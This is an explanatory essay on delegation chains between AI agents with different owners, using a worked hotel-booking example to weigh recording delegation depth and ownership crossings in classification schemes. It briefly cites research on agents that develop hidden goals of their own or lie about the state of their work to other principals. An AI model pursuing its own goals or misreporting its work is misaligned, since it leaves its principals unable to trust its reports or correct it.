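# Delegation Chains Between AI Agents with Different Owners

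## What a delegation chain across owners is

A delegation chain is a series of AI agents in which each one passes all or part of a task to the next. An *agent* is a language-model system that pursues a task over several steps and can act through tools or messages, so a chatbot that only answers questions is not one. A chain can stay inside one company or cross between owners, as when a person's agent engages a business's agent, which may in turn engage another business's agent. The person at the start then relies on software she cannot inspect, run by firms she may never have heard of.

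A classification of multi-agent systems could record the length of a delegation chain and the number of times it passes between agents with different owners. Whether these features are worth recording depends on what they track, and that depends on what passes from one agent to the next.

### Three handoffs and two changes of owner

Ana wants two nights in Lisbon for at most €400, with free cancellation, and tells her assistant to arrange the trip. The assistant delegates the accommodation booking to its own search sub-agent, which delegates it to a travel agency's agent. The agency's agent then delegates it to a hotel's agent, which reserves the room.

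The *owner* of an agent is the person or organisation that deploys it and can change or stop it. Ana owns the assistant and the search sub-agent, the agency owns the third agent, and the hotel owns the fourth. The company that supplies Ana's assistant could probably stop it too, which is one reason people disagree about who counts as an owner. The assistant is an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents.

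A *handoff* is one agent giving another all or part of a task. Ana's chain has three handoffs: assistant to search sub-agent, search sub-agent to agency, and agency to hotel. Her own instruction to the assistant does not count because it came from a person. All three handoffs are *sub-delegations*, meaning handoffs by an agent that received the task from someone else. The assistant got the task from Ana, and each later agent got its part from the agent before it.

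*Delegation depth* is the number of handoffs on the longest path from the first agent to the last, which is three in Ana's chain. If the assistant had also given the flights to a second sub-agent that did the work alone, there would be four handoffs, but the depth would still be three because the flight branch is only one handoff long. An *ownership crossing*, or principal crossing, is a handoff between agents with different owners. Ana's chain has two, the handoffs to the agency and to the hotel.

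An insurance company's claims agent might pass a file to a document-reading agent, which passes the medical bills to a pricing agent, which passes one odd bill to a fraud-checking agent. This chain is as deep as Ana's, but it never changes owner because the company owns all four agents. If Ana's assistant asks a weather company's agent whether it will rain in Lisbon, that is one handoff and one crossing, as long as answering a question counts as a small task.

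| Chain | Agents | Delegation depth | Ownership crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's hotel booking | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| The insurer's claim | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Ana's weather query | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Depth therefore does not predict the number of crossings. The weather query has a shorter chain than the insurer's but more crossings. The only fixed relation is that a single path cannot contain more crossings than handoffs. Neither number measures what is at stake. A wrong weather forecast leaves Ana without an umbrella, while the insurer's chain, which has no crossings, may decide whether a patient gets her money back.

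### What a handoff carries

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, argues that delegating a job involves assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting the job into pieces, and therefore involves accountability for the result. For a chain across owners, it helps to distinguish four things: the task, the instructions and limits that go with it, the authority to carry it out, and the responsibility for the result.

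*Authority* is what an agent is permitted to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu for a standards group called the Decentralized Identity Foundation, observes that a system may perform a task accurately while exceeding its authority. If Ana's card details are in a folder that the search sub-agent can read, the sub-agent can pay for a room, even if Ana never allowed it to. Software usually represents authority by an *access token*, a digital credential that specifies what its bearer may do, though a token seldom records all the conditions that the person had in mind. *Attenuation* is the rule that a handoff may pass on only the same authority or less. If Ana permits spending of €400, her assistant may permit the search sub-agent to spend €400 or €300, but not €500.

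*Responsibility* is the duty to answer for an outcome, and *liability* is its legal form. The agency may owe Ana an explanation and an apology for a lost booking, and it is also liable if the contract requires it to pay her.

The four need not move along the chain together. The search sub-agent can receive the task of finding a room without the authority to pay for it, which is a sensible arrangement. Authority can also travel without a task. Vogt noted in *Delegation of Tasks and Rights* that many existing systems transfer rights in a separate step from the task, so nothing ties the two together. For example, Ana might have given the agency's agent a token for her loyalty account in the spring. Unless the token expires or somebody revokes it, it still works in the autumn, when the agency is doing nothing for her.

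A task and its instructions can be separated just as easily. The search sub-agent might ask the agency for two nights in Lisbon under €400 but leave out the requirement for free cancellation. Conversely, the assistant might send the agency a standing rule (no non-refundable rooms for this customer) on a day when there is nothing to book.

Whoever delegates a task often remains responsible for it. An agency that promised Ana a room still has to answer to her if the hotel's agent loses the reservation. Mateescu writes in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that when organisations delegate, they redistribute responsibility rather than abolish it. Responsibility can also move without the work. A card company that guarantees a refund for failed bookings has taken on part of the duty to put things right, though it never looks for a hotel.

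Castelfranchi, in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, calls the two ends of this range basic and institutional delegation. In basic delegation, one party relies on another to carry out part of its plan, possibly without the other's knowledge. In institutional delegation, the usual kind in organisations, the first party also empowers the second and transfers some resources and some of its own duty. Two chains with the same depth and the same crossings can therefore differ considerably in what each party passes to the next.

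### Asking an outside agent and hiring one

The search sub-agent can ask the agency which rooms are free on 12 May and at what price, or it can tell the agency's agent to book one. Both messages go to a different owner, but only the booking instruction makes the agency's agent act for Ana.

Bucci and Lu argue that a system exercises authority only at execution, when it commits resources or changes the state of something. A system that analyses or recommends influences a decision without exercising authority. Paying a deposit exercises authority because it does both, while listing the available rooms does not. A free 24-hour hold on a room also counts as acting under their test, because it takes the room off the market even though it spends none of Ana's money. Queries can still cause harm. The agency learns Ana's dates from the query, and if its agent leaves the cheapest hotels off the list,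 she may make a worse choice without anyone having exceeded their authority.

Once the agency's agent is acting for Ana, it has two principals. A *principal* is a party on whose behalf an agent acts and to whom it is accountable. Ana is a principal because she is the customer, and the agency is one because it owns the agent. Their interests mostly coincide, since both want a booking, but they conflict when the hotel that pays the agency the best commission is not the one that suits Ana. Ana can withdraw her request, but only the agency can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off. Ana's own search sub-agent has her as its only principal.

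The hotel's agent has two principals as well, the hotel and the agency that engaged it. Whether it also owes anything directly to Ana depends on what the three parties agreed.

Whoever does a job may have different aims from the person who wanted it done, which economists have long studied as the principal-agent problem. Tomašev and colleagues say that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of their own, but they expect the problem to change when agents act for different people and organisations, with objectives that the other side does not know. They also describe the options of an agent deciding whether to delegate. It can do the job itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, go to an outside agent it already trusts, or try one it has never dealt with. These options differ in cost and confidence. In Ana's case, the agency takes the last option for her when it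 picks the hotel's agent, and she may learn of it only from the confirmation email.

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents with different principals and describes the problems that arise when no one principal has authority over all the agents. Nobody can settle a disagreement by giving an order. The agents cannot assume that the others follow the same policies or report honestly. Records of what happened are spread across several organisations, and each principal needs to be able to check them. The paper's main examples are peers, such as two engineers whose coding agents edit the same files. A hired agent is a slightly easier case, because a contract between customer and business can fix some of the rules beforehand. Still, if Ana and the agency disagree about what "free cancellation" covers, her assistant cannot overrule the agency's agent the way it could overrule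 its own search sub-agent.

### Bidding for tasks, and a theory of delegation

Chains of this shape are much older than language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) proposed a way for the processors, or nodes, in a distributed system to share work by negotiation. A node with a task becomes its manager and sends out an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must include, and a deadline. Nodes with spare capacity rank the announcements they receive and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager then ranks the bids and awards a contract.

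Smith illustrated the protocol with a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. Node 25 has processing power but no sensors, so it announces a job open only to nodes with sensors in its area. Node 42 bids, giving its position and a list of three sensors. Node 25 awards it a contract that names two of them. The selection is mutual because bidders favor a nearby manager and the manager favors a good spread of sensors.

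After winning a contract, a contractor may split its task and award contracts to other nodes, becoming the manager of those contracts. The scheme does not limit this sub-delegation to one round. But Smith's nodes were all parts of a single problem solver. A manager used bids to find the node best placed to do the work, and did not have to consider whether that node served someone else's interests. The contract net therefore describes delegation chains that can be many levels deep but do not cross between owners.

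Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, started from the question of what it means for one agent to act on behalf of another. They said delegations vary in whether the task can be sub-delegated, how fully it is specified and who keeps control, among other dimensions. They restated the theory in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999). In their notation, Delegates(A B x) means that A delegates the task x to B, where x = (α, g) consists of an action α and the resulting state of the world g. For Ana's booking, α is reserving a room and g is that she has a bed on 12 May.

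On their view, this is delegation because A needs or wants B's action and includes it in its own plan. In *weak* delegation, A expects B to do x anyway and plans around it, with no request or agreement. *Strict* delegation rests on an explicit agreement, in which B knows that A is relying on it and accepts the task. A delegation may also be *closed*, specifying every action, or *open*, specifying only a result or an abstract action and leaving the method to B. "Reserve room 12 at this rate" is closed, and "find Ana somewhere to stay" is open. Tomašev and colleagues describe a still more open case, in which the task delegated to an agent is to find other agents and assign work to them.

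Falcone and Castelfranchi also asked who checks that the work was done. A may check it, leave the checking to B, assign it to a third agent, or not have it checked. In a chain, this can differ at each handoff. Ana's assistant might verify the reservation with the hotel, or it might rely on the agency's confirmation, which may itself rely on the hotel agent's.

They concluded that agents can carry out a plan that nobody knows in full, although at least one agent knows each part. This can happen when A delegates only part of a plan, so B need not know the rest, and leaves the method open, so A need not know what B decides. In Ana's case, her assistant knows about her flights but not how the agency chose the hotel, and the agency doesn't know about the flights. They set aside cases in which the delegated agent pursues goals of its own, but such goals are likely to arise when the next agent has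 a different owner.

### What A2A and MCP do

A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol, is a standard for exchanging messages and tasks between agents. Each agent publishes an agent card that describes what it can do. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, another agent reads the card and sends a task without a person arranging the exchange. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states that the protocol aims to let agents discover each other's capabilities, agree on the form of their exchange (text, files or structured data), manage tasks together and share information without access to each other's internal state. Google announced the protocol on 9 April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, on 23 June, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). The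 Agentic AI Foundation reports that the first stable version followed in March 2026 and added signed agent cards, which let a reader verify an agent's identity cryptographically.

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard by which an agent calls tools and data sources. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Ana's assistant might use it to read her calendar or query a table of hotel prices. The assistant sends a server the tool's name and inputs, and the server returns the result. Under the July 2026 version of the standard, if the tool needs something more from the user, such as a confirmation, the server says so and the assistant repeats the call with the answer attached. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* summarises the division of labour as MCP for tools and A2A for agents. An MCP call to an ordinary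 database is therefore not a handoff, even when another company owns the database, because there is no agent at the other end to take on a task.

A2A may not suit chains across owners as well as its name implies. Google's specification describes independent agent systems from different vendors, while Qian and colleagues describe A2A as built for a single principal, with one orchestrator that assigns the work and resolves ambiguity. The two descriptions are partly compatible, since one company can run agents from several vendors and remain the only principal. Their criticism applies most strongly where two agents meet as equals. In a booking, the customer assigns work to the supplier, and A2A can carry the request from Ana's sub-agent to the agency. But a common message format does not give Ana control over the agency's agent or determine whose instructions take precedence if hers and the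 agency's conflict.

### How far agents already engage outside agents

Most of the public claims about A2A come from bodies that promote it. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) also reported active production deployments in several industries. The Agentic AI Foundation says A2A already runs in mobile platforms, cloud infrastructure, financial services and supply chains. These announcements do not include counts of handoffs. An organisation can support a standard without running any agents on it. A bank that uses A2A to connect its own agents has a production deployment, but its tasks never pass to an agent with a different owner, as in the insurer's chain above.

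People can already delegate the kind of errand Ana has in mind to consumer products. Mateescu points to Microsoft's Copilot Actions, which users can ask to book restaurants, organise travel or buy tickets while they do something else. In these cases, though, a person instructs an agent, and if the agent then fills in the restaurant's ordinary web form, the delegation depth is zero.

Qian and colleagues had agents with different principals work together. They ran seven live demonstrations with Anthropic's Claude model, including a family trip in which each member's agent argued for that member's preferences. In a separate benchmark, three agents reviewed code across several modules, and the protocol cut the total time from about 132 seconds, when the agents took turns and a human mediated, to 27. These results are evidence that such coordination can work in scenarios the researchers built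 themselves, but they don't show how common it is.

Usage figures are easier to find for tools. In announcing its July 2026 version, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, which programmers use to add MCP to their applications. Downloads are a loose proxy for use, because automated builds can fetch the same package repeatedly. In the same announcement, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, a company that sells software-monitoring tools, says agents now make nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries on its service. This is better evidence that agents are using a commercial service, though the figure is Honeycomb's own and covers only one company. By the definitions above, these queries are tool calls and add nothing to delegation depth.

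## The case for recording depth and ownership crossings

Ana's assistant can correct or stop its own search sub-agent, but not the agency's agent or the hotel's. That difference is the first reason to record ownership crossings. Depth is worth recording because each handoff may change the instruction, and puts the work further from the agent that first asked for it. Someone who knew the depth and the number of ownership crossings could judge how far a mistake might spread before anyone noticed it, and how many parties would have to cooperate to fix it.

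### One principal or several

Qian and colleagues divide sessions, in which a group of agents works together, into two kinds. A session is *single-principal* if every agent in it is accountable to the same principal, directly or through an orchestrator. It is *multi-principal* if at least two independent principals each have an agent in it and no principal has authority over the others' agents. The insurer's claim is a single-principal session, and Ana's booking is a multi-principal one.

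They argue that single-principal and multi-principal sessions differ in kind, because a multi-principal session has no common decision-maker, limited trust and records split between organisations. Disputes have to be settled by the principals themselves, by an arbitration rule they accepted beforehand, or by an arbiter they all recognise. Ana's assistant can believe its own sub-agent about which room was cheapest, but has less reason to believe the agency's agent, which may have different goals and a different tolerance for risk. The records also have to let each principal see who made a decision and what the decision-maker knew at the time.

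MPAC's boundary differs slightly from a change of owner. In the paper's main example, Alice and Bob are engineers on the same software team, and their agents both set out to change the team's login code. Neither engineer has authority over the other's agent, so the session is multi-principal. But their employer could presumably stop both agents, in which case there are two principals and one owner, and the employer can break the deadlock. The three differences apply in full only when the principals have no common superior, as is usual after an ownership crossing.

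Under the definition, Ana's booking would also be multi-principal whether it had one ownership crossing or two. The argument for counting crossings is that each new owner adds another set of logs and another party that has to agree to a remedy. If the hotel's agent engaged a payment company's agent to take the deposit, Ana would need that company's help too to trace a double charge.

### A risk analysis that assumes one owner

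Existing work on the risks of multi-agent systems gives a more practical reason to record ownership. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a guide from the Gradient Institute in Australia, covers only systems in which one organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed. It assumes that the agents share infrastructure and rules, such as access controls, and belong to a trusted network. It excludes systems with several owners because those may lack common protocols or coordinated oversight, and their agents may have conflicting or hostile objectives.

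Within that scope, they distinguish systems by five features: which agents can communicate with each other, how goals are divided among them, how they exchange messages, what each agent specialises in, and how much it remembers. They don't need to include ownership, since every system in scope has one owner. That assumption doesn't hold for Ana's chain, which is a strong reason to record at least whether a system has more than one owner.

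Agents with the same owner can still have conflicts of interest. One of the six failure modes in the guide is mixed motives, in which agents with individually sensible goals produce a bad result together. For example, a company's finance, HR and IT agents can compete for the same limited resources, but the company, unlike the owner of only one agent, can rewrite all of their goals.

The institute turned to the excluded systems a year later. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the boundary that a link between agents crosses "the central variable for governance". They sort deployments into three tiers. Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept common rules, and *open environments* have no central authority. They warn that a company can easily put itself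 in the wrong tier. A firm that built a customer-service agent to talk to people may believe it governs the whole system, but if a customer sends her own agent, the system includes one that the firm doesn't control. A classification that recorded crossings would require the firm to ask who its agent is dealing with.

But the tiers are a better reason to record the kind of crossing than the number. Ana's chain has two crossings whether it is federated or in an open environment. It is federated if her agency and hotel both trade on a booking platform whose rules bind them and her assistant. It is in an open environment if her assistant found the agency on the open web and no common rules apply. The number matters most where controls that work inside one organisation don't carry over to the next, and *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) lists carrying them over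 as a remaining challenge.

### How a small misreading travels

The main argument for recording depth comes from Tomašev and colleagues. They borrow the idea of a *zone of indifference* from the study of human organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically. They say that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone for current AI agents, and that an agent complies with any request that does not plainly violate them. When A delegates to B and B to C, a slight mismatch with the original intention can pass through every agent because none of them has a reason to refuse.

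Suppose Ana asks for free cancellation and her assistant shortens this to "flexible booking". The agency's agent takes "flexible" to mean that she can change the dates, and the hotel's agent reserves a room on those terms. Nobody has asked for anything forbidden, but Ana has a booking that she can reschedule but not cancel. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when an apparently safe request is ambiguous, and then question the delegator or ask a person to confirm.

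They argue for this mechanism but do not measure it. It requires that handoffs introduce errors and that later agents fail to catch them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how each handoff may compress, transform or lose context, until the last agent uses valid credentials to take an action that no longer matches what the user authorised. In their 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues say that agents typically accept a flawed input from another agent as a valid premise. In their example, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and a procurement agent places rush orders for the larger number. Their 2026 report cites some measured evidence from a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence. In that study, a flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only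 a small fraction of earlier errors.

In a simple model, each handoff has the same independent chance p of losing a requirement, and no later agent restores it. The chance that the requirement is lost after n handoffs is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises with depth. If p is 5%, the chance is 5% after one handoff and about 14% after three. If p is 1%, it is about 3% after three, so a longer chain of careful handoffs can be safer than a single careless one.

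In an example from the same 2026 report, a single handoff is enough to cause the trouble. A company chatbot asks a booking agent in ordinary prose for a trip to Sydney, and the booking agent fills the gaps with its own assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. When the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, the empty fields for airport and cabin class make the booking agent stop and ask. Depth is therefore a better guide to risk when comparing chains that use similar handoffs.

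### What the first agent cannot see

Even if every instruction arrives intact, the agent that delegates a task tends to know less about the work than the agent that does it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three reasons for this. Each agent works from its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, so a sub-agent has read things that the delegating agent has not. The delegating agent cannot observe the numerical parameters that determine the sub-agent's behaviour, and could not easily interpret them if it did. The delegating agent also usually sees an explanation of a decision rather than the reasoning that led to it.

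They argue that a delegating agent will not see some relevant information, because sub-agents receive information they do not automatically share and observing them fully would be laborious. The delegating agent would have to receive and process every search, tool call and intermediate step. They also argue that better technology would not remove the problem, because a model's internal workings would still be hard to interpret, and if monitoring took no effort, there would be little reason to delegate.

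Rauba and colleagues accept that hidden information does no harm when reports are truthful and goals fully agree. Much of their paper concerns models that develop goals of their own, and a reader may doubt how often that happens outside experiments. In a chain across owners, goals can also diverge when every agent follows its owner's instructions. For example, a travel agency's agent may faithfully follow instructions that lead it to steer Ana towards the hotel with the best commission. Things can go wrong even when goals agree, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats poor coordination as a separate source of *agency loss*, the gap between what the principal wanted and what it got.

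The formal model in Rauba and colleagues has one delegating agent and its sub-agents, with no further delegation. Extending it to a second handoff, suppose that A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and A hears about C's work only through B. Let W be what happened in C's work, K everything B has seen, and R the report B sends to A. Then

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; K)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. A cannot learn more about C's work from B's report than B knew, and will usually learn less because reports are summaries. The two sides can be equal, for example if B forwards everything it has seen, so a second handoff need not lose anything.

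It also takes away Ana's choice of whom to reward and for what. The standard remedy for hidden effort is to reward results, as when a mine owner who cannot watch a worker pays a bonus for finding gold. Ana could pay the agency extra for a room she can cancel, but the agency chooses the hotel and decides what to reward it for.

A could avoid the loss of information by checking C directly, as Ana's assistant might by contacting the hotel. Tomašev and colleagues note that this may be impossible because A may have a contract with B but not with C, the agents may use different monitoring protocols, or B may not want its client to know who its supplier is. These obstacles arise mostly between agents with different owners. If the insurer owns A, B and C, its staff can open C's logs whenever they think it worth the effort. This is the best reason to record depth and ownership crossings together,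 since depth gives the number of handoffs between the first agent and the last, and crossings show how many of those handoffs may be closed to inspection.

The argument for recording exact depth is weaker in long chains, because the fifth handoff only adds another intermediary, whereas the second replaces first-hand reports with second-hand ones. Still, some authorization designs already count handoffs to limit them, including those in *Bounded Agents* (2026) and *Overlaying Governance* (2026), and Tomašev and colleagues expect accountability to suffer as chains lengthen.

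### Two chains that differ only in their owners

Suppose Ben books his trip through a tour operator that runs its own hotels. The operator's assistant delegates to a search agent, which delegates to a sales agent, which delegates to a reservation agent at the hotel. Ana's chain is also a line of four agents with the same roles, so both chains have a depth of three. Each agent may act without human approval up to the same spending limit, so the level of autonomy is also the same. But the operator owns all of Ben's agents, while Ana's chain has three owners and two crossings.

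Both rooms turn out to be non-refundable. At the tour operator, one engineer can read all four logs, find the handoff where "free cancellation" disappeared and change the instructions of the agent that dropped it. Ana can check only what her own two agents sent. If the condition was still there when the request reached the agency, she has to ask the agency and the hotel what happened next, and each may reply, perhaps truthfully, that its agent followed its rules. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) observes that every step can be legitimate on its own platform while the parties have no shared way to verify that the whole chain stayed within the original authorization.

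A user who knew only the layout, roles and autonomy could not tell these situations apart. From the number of crossings, Ana could conclude before paying that stopping her assistant might not stop the hotel's agent, and that she should get the cancellation terms from the hotel itself. Ben could conclude that one company can correct every agent involved, but not that he controls them. His chain has no crossings even though he owns none of the agents, because a person's first instruction does not count as a handoff.

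An auditor could conclude that one organisation should hold all the records of Ben's booking, and that no organisation holds all of Ana's. The depth of three means there are three handoffs at which she can compare what one agent sent with what the next received. She would still need the owners' names, because two crossings can involve three owners, as in Ana's case, or two, if an agency's agent passed part of the job back to another of Ana's agents.

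A regulator's order to the tour operator would cover every agent in Ben's chain, but an order to Ana's agency would not cover the hotel's agent. With the same information about many systems, the regulator could estimate how often a duty placed on a single company would fail to cover the whole chain, and decide whether to require agreements between companies instead.

Because the two chains are equally deep, comparing them tests only the case for recording crossings. Depth is less clearly new information, since anyone with a complete diagram of the handoffs can count them. Recording it adds information when a classification gives only a broad type of layout. For example, "Centralised orchestrator with specialised delegates", one of the types in the 2025 guide by Reid and colleagues, does not by itself indicate whether a delegate has passed its part on again. Even a complete diagram of who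 sends tasks to whom would not show who owns the agents.

### Which claims need evidence

Some of this case is true by definition. If only the hotel can change or stop its agent, then Ana cannot. The claims about consequences are empirical and have to be tested.

One claim is that errors build up as chains get longer. Barrak's result concerns whether later agents repair a bad plan. Testing the effect of depth would require giving the same task, in the same message format, to chains of different lengths. The effect may be small in current practice. For their later report, Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups in mid-2026. They found that some companies' customer-facing systems hand queries from one agent to another, but typically pass on the whole original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

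Another claim is that a handoff to a different owner fails more often, or is harder to put right, than a handoff inside one organisation. The demonstrations by Qian and colleagues do not settle this. In one, Alice's agent and Bob's agent were asked separately how to resolve their clash over the login code, and both said that Alice's security fix should go first. But both agents ran on the same company's model, and the researchers leave for future work a rigorous analysis of participants who lie about the state of the work.

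How much an owner can see is also an empirical question. A contract may give the agency full access to the hotel agent's logs, while two departments of one insurer may keep their logs from each other. A fair experiment would keep the agents, task and messages the same, and vary only whose interests each agent serves and whose records an investigator may open.

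## The case for keeping the existing dimensions

There is a case for leaving depth and crossings out of classifications, even if errors travel down a chain and a change of owner makes them harder to fix. Every extra dimension makes a scheme harder to use, and the ones that researchers already record may be enough. A *dimension* is a feature by which a scheme sorts systems, and its *characteristics* are the values it can take. For example, autonomy is a dimension, and "needs approval for every action" is one of its characteristics. The terms come from research on information systems, where *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) describes taxonomies as systems that help researchers make sense of things by their dimensions and characteristics.

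### What published schemes record

Surveys of how agents work together focus mostly on layout. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration by the agents involved, its type (cooperation, competition or a mixture), its structure (centralised, decentralised or hierarchical), its strategy (whether agents follow fixed rules, assigned roles or probabilistic models) and its coordination (whether the channels between agents stay fixed or change with the task). In a hierarchical structure, agents sit in layers and interact mainly with their own layer and adjacent ones. This implies some depth, but the scheme does not record the number of layers. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) has two axes, one for how the agents are organised and one for how individual agents interact. Its hierarchical type is a tree or pyramid, which also implies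 depth without specifying the number of layers.

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) also separates systems whose agents all run on the same language model from systems that mix models. This distinction doesn't record who owns each agent, though it can look as if it does. Ana's assistant and the hotel's agent might run on the same model, while the insurer might use a different model for each of its four agents.

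Other schemes describe one agent or system at a time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, use eight, each with four levels. Collaboration between agents came up in six of the twelve earlier papers they drew on for their list, but they did not make it a dimension. It is covered in part by the top levels of two dimensions, where a system deals freely with several other actors or creates sub-agents of its own.

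Two schemes focus more on what can go wrong. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an organisation's agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. *System reach* runs from a single internal system to third-party systems, and *control authority* runs from an agent that works alone to one that orchestrates a fleet of others. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) uses three dimensions. *Delegated authority* covers the changes a system may make and the approval it needs. *Temporal persistence* covers whether its goals, memory and credentials outlast a single step or session. *Environmental coupling* covers how directly it affects live services, other people or physical equipment.

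Tomašev and colleagues classify acts of delegation rather than systems. Their seven axes are the delegator (human or AI), the delegatee (human or AI), task characteristics, granularity, autonomy, monitoring and reciprocity. Granularity is whether the requested objective is fine or coarse, and a delegatee given a coarse one may have to split it further. Monitoring can be continuous, periodic or triggered by events. Reciprocity covers agents that delegate to each other.

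The task axis alone has eleven parts: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background and sensitive information the job requires) and subjectivity. These help match a task to its safeguards. For example, a task that needs no context can go to a less trusted agent, while an irreversible one needs stricter limits. But "AI delegates to AI" describes all three handoffs in Ana's chain, even though one of them stays within her own software.

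At least two schemes include ownership or something close to it, though neither counts crossings. Qian and colleagues divide sessions into single-principal and multi-principal ones, and the 2026 report by Reid and colleagues uses three governance tiers.

In the table, "implied" means that a recorded feature gives some information about depth or ownership without stating it.

| Scheme | Dimensions | Delegation depth | Ownership |
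|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Actors, type, structure, strategy, coordination | Implied by hierarchical structure | Absent |
| *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* | Organisation, interaction | Implied by hierarchical organisation | Absent |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Absent | Absent |
| Wissuchek and Zschech | Knowledge scope, perception, reasoning, interactivity, operation, contextualisation, self-improvement, normative alignment | Implied only where a system creates sub-agents | Absent |
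| Liu and colleagues | Autonomy, decision scope, temporal coupling, action authority, system reach, blast radius, persistence, reversibility, control authority, data sensitivity, aggregation risk, data egress paths | Implied by control authority | Implied by system reach |
| Zhu and Cai | Delegated authority, temporal persistence, environmental coupling | Absent | Absent |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Delegator, delegatee, task characteristics, granularity, autonomy, monitoring, reciprocity | Implied by granularity | Absent |
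| Reid and colleagues (2026 report) | Tier of shared governance | Absent | Explicit, as a tier |

None of the eight has a column for the number of handoffs or crossings. That could be an oversight or good judgement.

### What a new dimension has to do

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, wanted to replace the largely ad hoc way people in their field built taxonomies. In their view, a taxonomy is neither true nor false, and its builders should judge it by how well it classifies the things it is for. Their example was a taxonomy of mobile applications, which should help people tell whether a new application is novel, a significant variation on an existing one or a repeat of one.

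A new dimension has to separate systems that users need to tell apart and that the other dimensions group together, so the fact that chains have lengths and owners isn't enough to justify adding dimensions for them. Nickerson and colleagues also describe *reduction*, a procedure they take from the social scientist Kenneth Bailey, in which the researcher starts with an extensive set of dimensions and removes some until the scheme is parsimonious enough.

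Wissuchek and Zschech, who followed a similar approach, list their criteria for a classification scheme. It should have intuitive groupings, include a place for every system, and differ from competing schemes. It should also have as few dimensions as possible, and each dimension should reveal variation between systems and have characteristics that do not overlap. When they applied these criteria to their own draft, they merged self-evaluation into reasoning and combined the range of a system's actions with its interactivity, because the concepts overlapped. They dropped memory as a dimension because a system can have short-term and long-term memory at once.

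Defenders of the existing dimensions can ask that depth and crossings be treated the same way. Adding them as dimensions would give readers two more columns to compare. Eight dimensions with four levels each allow 4⁸ = 65,536 profiles, and two more such dimensions would allow over a million. Wissuchek and Zschech tested their scheme on 43 systems, so nearly all the profiles would be empty in either case.

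### Reading depth and crossings off a graph

The most direct argument for leaving both numbers out is that anyone with the right diagram can calculate them. Draw a graph with a point for each agent and an arrow from u to v whenever u hands v a task. If no task comes back round to an agent that already handled it, give each agent a level:

d(v) = 0 if no agent handed v a task, and otherwise d(v) = 1 + the largest d(u) among the agents that did

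The depth of the chain is the largest level in the graph. In Ana's booking the levels are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the depth is 3. Each agent v has an owner, ω(v). The number of crossings on a path is the number of its arrows u → v where ω(u) ≠ ω(v), which is two for Ana's chain.

The labelled graph therefore determines both numbers, so adding them as two extra columns gives no new information in a scheme that already includes the graph. Some designers already work from such graphs. Tran and colleagues describe a system for playing Minecraft in which a graph without loops fixes in advance which agent receives whose output.

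The argument works for depth if somebody keeps the graph and not just a category such as "hierarchical". If it is a graph of messages, somebody also has to mark which ones are handoffs, because agents send each other answers, questions and objections too.

Crossings pose a more serious problem, because even a complete graph cannot show them without owner labels. In a line of four agents, each of the three arrows may or may not join different owners, which gives eight possible patterns. One has no crossings, three have one, three have two, and one has three. Ben's chain, in which a single tour operator owns all four agents, produces exactly the same graph as Ana's.

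The labels are also missing from the formal descriptions. Tran and colleagues define an agent as a = {m, o, e, x, y}, where m is its model, o its objective, e its environment, x its input and y its output. The definition doesn't include the owner, but one could easily add it and leave the dimensions of the scheme as they are. This seems the best version of the redundancy argument, since it keeps the scheme short and still lets anyone calculate the crossings. But anyone who makes this argument concedes that someone must record who owns each agent, which is most of what those who want to count crossings ask for.

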